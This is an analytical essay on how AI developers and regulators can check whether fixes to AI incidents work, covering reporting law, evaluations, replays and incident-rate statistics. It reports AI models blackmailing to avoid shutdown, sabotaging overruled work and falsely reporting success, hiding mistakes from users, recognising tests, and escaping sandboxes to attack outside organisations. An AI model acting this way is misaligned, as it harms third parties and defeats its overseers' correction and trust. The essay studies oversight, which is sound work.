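The US guidance has the most specific test. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and the National Law Review. This is much better than relying on a signature, but it tests the controls only against what an agent has already done,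 and the next agent may do something different. The practices don't appear to include a second review after the agents have been running for a while.

OpenAI uses investigations of serious incidents to inform its risk assessments where applicable, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That could lead staff to reconsider an earlier fix, but it isn't a scheduled check of whether the fix worked. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, said it was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027 and may include mandatory reporting.

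Nuclear plants have to do more. A plant's written report must describe its corrective actions and mention earlier similar events at the same plant, so readers can see whether the problem has come back. NRC inspectors then check a sample of the fixes, although, as described earlier, often before the problems have had much time to recur.

### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations. Two of them would widen the duty to report so that it covers near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. Together, these changes would cover events like the Hugging Face attack.

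GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood, investigate the attack. According to Mission Local, they could examine only an 18-day period and agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had fixed the problem. Their report was therefore valuable for understanding what the agents did, but it did not establish whether the fix had worked.

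Two more recommendations are to require developers to preserve specified data and to create more reliable ways to tell whose agent caused an incident. A company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know it was an AI agent, let alone which developer was running it. Better attribution would let victims report incidents that the developer had missed, giving evaluators a second list to compare with the developer's own. If legislators later changed the definition of an incident, analysts could use the preserved logs to count earlier events under the new definition.

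Kara also proposes a trial of *safe harbours*, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. As with aviation's confidential reporting system, investigators would probably learn more, but the number of reports would be a poor measure of safety.

The last recommendation is the most relevant to fixes. Developers would have to plan how to correct failures, someone would check that they had made the changes, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. This would be a real advance on present law, but as worded it checks only whether fixes are implemented. A regulator could confirm that OpenAI had installed every new network filter and still not know whether its agents broke out less often.

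A small addition to the plan would let the developer check whether the fix worked. The plan could state which event the fix should make rarer, how often that event now occurs per million agent tasks, how large a reduction the developer expects and when it would count again. The NRC's reviewers could assess the station blackout rule because their predecessors had written down what they expected it to achieve. The second count would be hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as the number of agent tasks, and none of GovAI's seven headline recommendations mentions exposure.

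### The case against wider duties

The most serious objection is legal. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and that a federal inquiry into several developers has also been reported. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep some of the findings confidential. That is sensible advice for a company, but the regulator may learn less as a result.

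Companies may stop looking for incidents if their own candid reports become the main evidence against them. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. But silence offers less protection when victims can go public themselves, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The risk that companies will stop looking is a stronger reason to protect prompt reports than to have no duty to report. That protection would have to be limited, or a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it.

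Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, though finding old incidents can take a lot of work. OpenAI's review of its past agent activity covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI systems flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times. Smaller companies would find such a search much harder. Opponents have already won concessions in California. While SB 53 was still a bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California Assembly committee. Auditors could have checked whether safety fixes worked.

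Incident reports can also contain sensitive detail. A description of how an agent escaped can help someone repeat the escape, and the agent's logs may include customers' private data or a victim's passwords. Participants in a NIST workshop raised the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting the sensitive information in it, according to MeriTalk. The problem mostly concerns full reports, since the number of incidents per million tasks gives an attacker nothing to use. SB 53 exempts full reports from California's public records law.

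The last objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 includes a blocked attempt to go beyond the agent's limits. If each attempt had to be reported as a near miss, the developer would file 1,000 written reports a month, and nobody would read them. English and Welsh hospitals had a similar problem with their national reporting system. OpenAI favours disclosing cases of uncertain importance, but has warned that some may prove to be isolated events, according to Hospodářské noviny's *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*.

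But a regulator can follow a trend in near misses without a written report on each one. A developer could send a monthly count by type, together with the number of tasks, and write full reports only on serious cases. Auditors could check the counts against a random sample of the logs. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, separates the formal reporting of qualifying incidents from the continuous exchange of safety information. Monthly counts would fit the second category. With 1,000 near misses a month, a regulator could detect a 25% reduction within weeks, provided that the near misses were mostly independent and the monitoring hadn't changed.

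## What does an AI developer's test of a fix show?

The new AI laws don't appear to require developers to check whether their fixes work, but developers do test many fixes. They usually run an *evaluation*, in which researchers give an AI model a fixed set of tasks and score what it does. If a model sometimes deletes files without permission, for example, researchers can build a scenario likely to trigger this behavior, run it several hundred times and record the share of runs in which the model deletes something. They then retrain the model or tighten its controls and repeat the test.

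An AI developer's test of a fix has two big advantages over counting accidents at a chemical plant. First, researchers can repeat a rare situation as often as they like. They need about 480 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 22% from one of 15%, which is often practical. Second, they can put the old and new versions through the same scenario to see what would have happened without the fix. It is harder to work out whether a lower failure rate in the test means fewer incidents outside it.

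### Anthropic's blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email learned that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

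A drop from 96% to zero is far too large to be luck, but the two figures come from different models, which may differ in many ways besides the fix. Anthropic's smaller experiments are better evidence about the cause, because they changed only the training data.

Anthropic first looked for the source of the blackmail. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or the model might have picked up the tendency earlier, from the text it first learned from. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its later training on a small model, bad behaviour became only slightly less common before levelling off. The company now thinks the tendency came mostly from the earlier stage and that later training failed to remove it. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task.

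Researchers then tried several kinds of extra training. They first trained the model on scenarios very similar to the test, keeping only the responses in which it had resisted temptation. This worked surprisingly badly, but rewriting the responses to include reasoning about the model's values worked much better. They also tried conversations in which the model only advises a user who faces the dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal.

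| Extra training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the test | Average of three tests, including blackmail | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | Average of three tests | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about Claude's intended character, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Blackmail test | 65% | 19% |

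The advice training produced the most persuasive of these results. It needed only about 1/28 as much data as the largest set of test-like scenarios, and none of its examples showed an AI in danger of being shut down. The model must therefore have learned something more general than the right answer to the blackmail test.

Anthropic also tested for other kinds of misbehaviour with a broader set of tests, its automated alignment assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of this assessment. Training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve the broader score. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on artificial temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did in situations far from its training. Anthropic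 would have missed this if it had checked only the blackmail rate.

A later stage of training can also undo an earlier fix. Anthropic trained several versions of a small model further using *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. This is reassuring, but the training environments were aimed at harmlessness. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks might weaken the fix more.

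### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a developer runs the blackmail scenario 1,000 times after a fix and sees no blackmail. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. That is good enough if agents almost never face the situation. But if a million agents a year faced it, there could be as many as 3,000 cases of blackmail.

More runs would lower that limit, but only for this scenario. Anthropic's suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. If those three were a random sample of dangerous situations, a model that behaved perfectly in all of them could still misbehave in up to 63% of such situations. They aren't a random sample, so this limit is only an illustration. A developer who wants to know how widely a fix applies should therefore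 add more scenarios before adding more runs.

### When the model recognises the test

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model with a perfect score, but Anthropic decided not to report full results from the suite. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the explanation in the model's *system card*, the safety document Anthropic published with it. The model had often said, in all three scenarios, that it might be in a test. Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency.

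Claude Haiku 4.5's blackmail rate of zero is weaker evidence than Claude Opus 4's 96%, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. This doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 would blackmail a real person.

A model's recognition of tests can distort a before-and-after comparison, as a change in reporting habits can. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. The old version recognises 10% of tests, so it misbehaves in 45% of runs. The new version recognises 80%, so it misbehaves in 10%. The developer would record a reduction of more than three-quarters, although the new version is as likely as the old one to misbehave in any situation it takes to be real.

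Models can also behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about what a test is looking for. Models that did this a lot obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and suggests that what a model thinks the test is for may help to explain it. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about finishing the task. A developer therefore can't correct for a model recognising a test by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

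OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. This is the best argument for continuing to run such tests, because it suggests they can rank models correctly even when the rates are wrong. But the ranking could also be wrong if a developer trains one of the models on scenarios close to the test, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

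### How the choice of scenario shapes the rate

Researchers who study misbehaviour look for situations in which models misbehave, so the rates they report are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The incident rate in real use depends on how often each situation comes up as well as on how the model handles it:

incident rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs × how often the model fails in it)

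Suppose a blackmail-like situation comes up once in ten million tasks and the model fails in 96% of such cases, causing about one incident per ten million tasks. Now suppose one task in 100 gives the model a chance to delete the wrong file, and it does so in 0.1% of those cases. That would cause 100 incidents per ten million tasks. Fixing the file problem would prevent far more incidents, even though its failure rate in the test is much lower. Fixing the blackmail problem could still matter more if the one incident were bad enough.

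The search for failures also creates a form of regression to the mean. Suppose the old model fails in 50 of 1,000 possible scenarios, and researchers find those 50 and turn them into a test. The developer then retrains the model in a way that doesn't make it safer, but the new model fails in a new random set of 50. The failure rate on the test falls from 100% to about 5%, while the rate over all 1,000 scenarios stays at 5%. To avoid this, researchers need to search again, just as hard, for scenarios in which the new model fails.

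Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a new search of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which is linked to the original blackmail study. They used an AI auditor to put recent models from six companies through simulated jobs, then read the transcripts for serious failures.

In one scenario, an agent works at a fictional AI laboratory that is about to remove part of a model's ability to report on its own states. The agent has objected, and the project's leader has overruled it. Playing the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of these, it replaced the procedure's data with zeros, so the job finished normally but changed nothing, and then reported success.

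The five Claude models in this scenario all came out after Claude Haiku 4.5, so they are among the models with perfect scores on the blackmail test. Together they interfered without permission in 39 of 100 runs, although they told the team every time. This is much less serious than blackmail, because the team can reverse a change that it knows about. But it shows that the training that removed blackmail did not stop these models from overriding the people in charge. It is encouraging that they never hid their interference, but with 100 runs, the true rate of hidden interference in this scenario could still be as high as about 3%.

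Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates. They ran each model only 20 times, so Claude Opus 4.8's five interventions are consistent with a true rate between 11% and 47%. They had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model might do well only because the researchers hadn't searched as hard for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

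A second scenario shows how a fix could replace one failure with another. An agent works on the laptop of a man who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead his investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it sent details from his files to a lawyer and later, after he had told it to stop, warned the investors. A developer that trained its model to be tougher on fraud might get fewer cases of the first kind and more of the second, so it should count both.

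### Forecasting from tests

Some researchers have tried to estimate failure rates in use directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send it billions.

The researchers estimate the probability that the model would produce the bad behaviour in response to each test prompt, even if it is tiny, so they don't need to observe a failure. They can often calculate this probability from those the model assigns to each successive word, or they can sample many responses to the same prompt. The highest probability among the prompts rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Researchers can therefore use the prompts with the highest probabilities to estimate how high it would rise with more prompts than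 they have tested.

For example, suppose that the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, and that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4, then to −2.7 and −1.8. We would then expect the worst of a million prompts to have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. The original test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, but someone who sent the worst of the million prompts a hundred times would probably get the instructions.

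Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer could compare forecasts from before and after a fix to see whether it helped with the worst prompts as well as typical ones. But the method depends on the prompts people send after release resembling those in the test. It doesn't account for new uses of the model, or for an attacker who works out a kind of prompt that nobody has tried.

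OpenAI has instead tried to make its tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) say that most safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent real use and are easy to recognise as tests. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove details that identify people, keep the start of each conversation and have the new model write the next response. They can then count how often the new model does something undesirable. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started using the method in its safety reviews before release.

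The conversations contain common and rare situations in roughly the right proportions, so researchers don't have to guess how often each one comes up. If they run the old and new models on the same conversations, a change in what users ask for can't explain a difference in the models' results.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time. The value of that result depends on how varied the changes were. If 90% of the errors became rarer with each new model, someone who always guessed "rarer" would be right 90% of the time. The direction of a change is also much easier to predict than its size, and a developer needs to know the size to decide whether a fix is good enough.

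Conversations with an earlier model are an imperfect guide to the next one. People may bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and they will react to what it says. Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and other software. OpenAI uses a second language model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools, based on recorded sessions and a copy of the files. It acknowledges that inconsistencies in these imitations can reveal that the situation is artificial, so the agent may still recognize that it is being tested.

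The method also needs many conversations to find rare failures. OpenAI would have to regenerate about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. For failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for, it has AI auditors search for conditions that trigger them. It then turns some of their findings into fixed tests for comparing models and checking mitigations. Those tests can show whether a known failure has come back, but the failure rates on them again depend on how hard the auditors searched.

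### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

A replay measures something different from a behavioural test. In one replay, OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system on the record of what its agents did during the July attack on Hugging Face. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

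This is good evidence that the new system can detect that particular escape, and that staff would have had time to stop the attack. It is much stronger evidence than a document stating that the company has improved its monitoring. The October US guidance recommends this kind of check before an operator restarts an agent.

But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it already knew what the agents had done. If engineers adjusted the system with this case in mind, the replay partly tested whether it could catch an attack it had been adjusted to catch. Even if they did not, the replay covers only one case. If the July escape were a random draw from all possible escapes, catching it would be compatible with a system that misses up to 95% of them.

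The July recording also shows only what the agents did under the old controls, not how they would have responded to new ones. If somebody had interrupted them after half an hour, they might have stopped or tried another route.

A replay of an attack also can't show how often the system raises false alarms. If the system also produced 500 alerts a day about harmless activity, the correct alert would still appear 30 minutes after the escape, but the staff might take a day to reach it. OpenAI could measure the false alarm rate by running the system on several weeks of ordinary agent activity and counting the alerts. It would also need to measure how quickly people respond, which it could do with unannounced drills.

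An incident in September provided some of the missing evidence. During training, a model exploited a configuration mistake and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. Unlike the replay, this was a new event, and it tested the human response as well as the alert. It was also a failure of containment. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described the company's work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment after the Hugging Face attack, and a month later a model was on the internet again without permission. The evidence that OpenAI had become better at noticing escapes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had become better at preventing them.

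### The evidence for resuming training

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the September escape and resumed it on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, restricted its networks further and told the makers of the affected software.

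One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. The search also made other people's systems safer, and it shows that the agents were capable enough to make this a serious test.

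According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI said that it had found no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route that agents could hide, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. OpenAI's case for restarting therefore relied on monitoring as well as containment.

A developer can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. By the capture-recapture method, there are about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws. The teams have found 14, so about six remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are more likely to find the easy flaws. But it is more informative than the number repaired, which doesn't show how many are left. Repeating the search after the repairs would show whether the number remaining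 had fallen.

The strongest part of OpenAI's case is a change that doesn't depend on such estimates. The company now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This ranks high in the hierarchy of controls because it removes a connection that agents could misuse and doesn't rely on their good behaviour. The restriction could still fail, since the test agents reached the internet from environments that were meant to be closed. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it didn't describe those safeguards.

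The restriction also does little for agents that people use outside the company, many of which need the internet for their tasks. If models get access to the live internet only after release, developers will have fewer chances to see beforehand how the models behave online.

METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

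OpenAI has since given four outside organisations deeper access to its models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

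These reviews could become part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for the October restart would have to state, for example, how often OpenAI expects agents to escape and how quickly staff must respond. Assessors could then compare both with what happens during the run.

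## Can an AI developer show that incidents in real use have fallen?

Tests and replays measure how an AI system behaves in situations that researchers have chosen. To learn whether a fix reduced incidents in real use, a developer needs comparable incident rates from before and after the fix. OpenAI has published a before-and-after estimate for ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. The figures published so far on the agent incidents of 2026 are not enough to make one.

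### ChatGPT's responses to people in distress

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had trained the new version to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional help. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI claimed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common.

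OpenAI estimated these reductions from live conversations, comparing the new model with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. It also ran two kinds of test on conversations chosen to be difficult. In one, an automated system scored more than 1,000 conversations of each type. In the other, clinicians rated about 1,800 responses in total, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. The table shows the reduction in undesirable responses on each measure.

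| Type of conversation | Live use | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

All nine figures show improvement, which is encouraging. But OpenAI gave no failure rates for live use, no number of conversations and no margin of error. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and readers can't tell how much of it might be due to chance.

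Finding the right conversations to measure is also hard. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. Suppose a million messages include 100 of this kind, and a detector finds 80 of them but also flags 1,000 harmless messages. If ChatGPT responds badly to 24 of the 80 and well to everything else, its failure rate among flagged messages is 24 in 1,080, or 2.2%. A better detector that found the same 80 but flagged only 100 harmless messages would put the rate at 24 in 180, or 13%, with no change in the model. OpenAI's comparison is fair only if it used the same detector and the same standard in both periods, which it probably did but didn't state.

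The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. This much disagreement tends to make an improvement look smaller than it is. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad responses then fell from 40% to 10%, they would record a fall from 43% to 22%, which is a cut of 49% instead of 75%. Along with the different baseline, this may help explain why the clinicians' figures are the lowest. Their ratings could also be biased, because they belonged to a network that OpenAI had built, some of them had written ideal responses for the company, and OpenAI didn't say whether they knew which model had produced each response.

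OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good response, trained the model on them and measured it against them. So ChatGPT could have become better at meeting the definitions without helping people as much as the figures suggest. At best, the result is evidence for the fourth of the six claims in the first section, that a dangerous condition became rarer. It doesn't show that fewer people hurt themselves, which OpenAI could learn only by tracking what happens to users outside the chat.

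OpenAI also made changes besides the new model. In late September, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on a new system that could switch a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the fall in self-harm failures to both the model and additional safeguards, so the 65% isn't an estimate of the model's effect alone.

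Comparable rates from 2026 are hard to find, though some may exist in the developers' long technical documents. In May, OpenAI described a further change, meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that build up gradually, and reported results from internal tests. OpenAI has also monitored the summaries that agents write of their work so that they can continue a long task. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training that model and in 0.27% of those for GPT-6 Astra. That is a fall of 87%, but it comes from training rather than real use, and the two models may have had different tasks.

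Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than one response in 10,000, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the model's system card. Without an earlier rate from the same monitoring, this can't show an improvement. At that rate, there could still be up to 10,000 cases in 100 million responses.

### Why the 2026 agent incidents don't form a trend

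On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three. The test prompts stated that the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

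In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Its third report, on 9 October, covered the false murder tip and the visa applications described earlier.

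None of these incidents were published before July. Three were published in July, one in September and more in October. These dates mostly reflect when Anthropic searched for incidents. The first incident occurred in January and others followed from April onwards, and nobody can yet be sure that the list is complete.

Dividing incidents by the number of transcripts searched doesn't help much in judging whether they have become rarer. The first search found six runs in which Claude attacked a real organisation, or one in 23,500. Adding the January run makes seven in the wider search's 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower largely because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which no such attack could have happened. A useful measure of exposure would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task and an accidental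 connection to the internet.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. A count of misalignment cases would therefore have risen without any new incident.

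Incidents are no easier to count from OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* says the company described these as individual cases, not evidence of how often its models misbehave. The six reports also left out a case OpenAI already knew about, an agent's breach of an Australian government website. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls its slow track, which would explain the omission.

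In August OpenAI had also begun to monitor much more of its agents' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI will therefore find incidents after August that it would have missed before.

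*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new Anthropic classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs. If it works, some events that would have been incidents will become near misses. Incidents would then fall and near misses would rise, even if the models tried to escape just as often. That would be a real safety improvement, but publishing only one of the two counts would give a misleading picture of it.

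The largest reported number comes from an Axios article, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total included incidents from both tests and real use, and counted failed attempts to get around safeguards as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The sources also said that the companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, that would be one in every ten runs out of 300,000, but one in every 10,000 out of 300 million. The figure is good evidence that public disclosures cover a small part of what the companies have found, but it can't show whether incidents are becoming more or less common.

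### How long incidents stay hidden

Two of the 2026 cases have unusually complete dates. One is the false tip, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The other is the Australian breach, in which an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

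| Stage | False police tip | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer found it | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| Developer told the organisation affected | 7 October, 9 days after that | 10 September, at least 29 days after that |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

(Press reports often give 84 days for Australia, which combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.)

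Finding the false tip took much longer than reporting it. With the Medicare breach, OpenAI also spent about a month or more on what it described to ITPro as "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It then emailed a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The website stayed online until 15 September, leaving the weakness open for almost three months after an agent had found it.

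Other delays were shorter or much longer. OpenAI took ten days to find a case in May in which a model used somebody else's exposed access key. In October 2025 a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite as a source, according to The Indian Express. This appears to be a case that, according to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026, about seven months later. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

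Delays like these make the latest months look safer than they were, as late injury reports do. The delays are also a misleading measure of progress, because they look shorter for recent incidents even if detection hasn't improved. For example, the September incidents known in early October were all found within about five weeks, and any slower discoveries are still to come. A fairer measure would be the share of each month's incidents that the developer found within 30 days, revised as older cases turn up.

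The affected organisations rarely supply the missing information. The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam and didn't know it came from an AI model. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare website, learned of the breach from OpenAI. The two hacked companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the hacks. Comparing a developer's list of incidents with a list from the victims, as in the capture-recapture method, won't work if the victims' list is almost empty.

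### How a count can triple while the rate halves

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 2 million tasks in the quarter before a fix. The developer monitors 30% of the tasks, and its monitor catches 60 incidents, half of those that occur in the monitored tasks. In the quarter after the fix, the agents carry out 3 million tasks. The developer now monitors 90% of them, and its monitor catches 216 incidents, 80% of those that occur in the monitored tasks.

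To estimate the true number, we divide the incidents found by the share of all incidents that the developer could expect to find:

estimated incidents = incidents found / (share of tasks monitored × share of incidents caught)

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 60 | 216 |
| Share of all incidents found | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Estimated incidents | 400 | 300 |
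| Tasks | 2 million | 3 million |
| Estimated rate per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |

The number of incidents found rose to 3.6 times its old level, while the estimated incident rate halved. Adjusting only for the number of tasks would not have revealed this fall, because incidents found per 10,000 tasks rose from 0.3 to 0.72.

If the estimated shares of incidents that each monitor caught are right, random variation in the two counts gives a 95% range for the reduction of about a third to just over 60%. Errors in those shares could change the estimate more than that. If the old monitor had caught 80% of incidents, as the new one did, the old rate would have been 1.25 per 10,000 and the fix would have cut it by only 20%. If the old monitor had caught all of them, the fix would not have reduced the rate at all.

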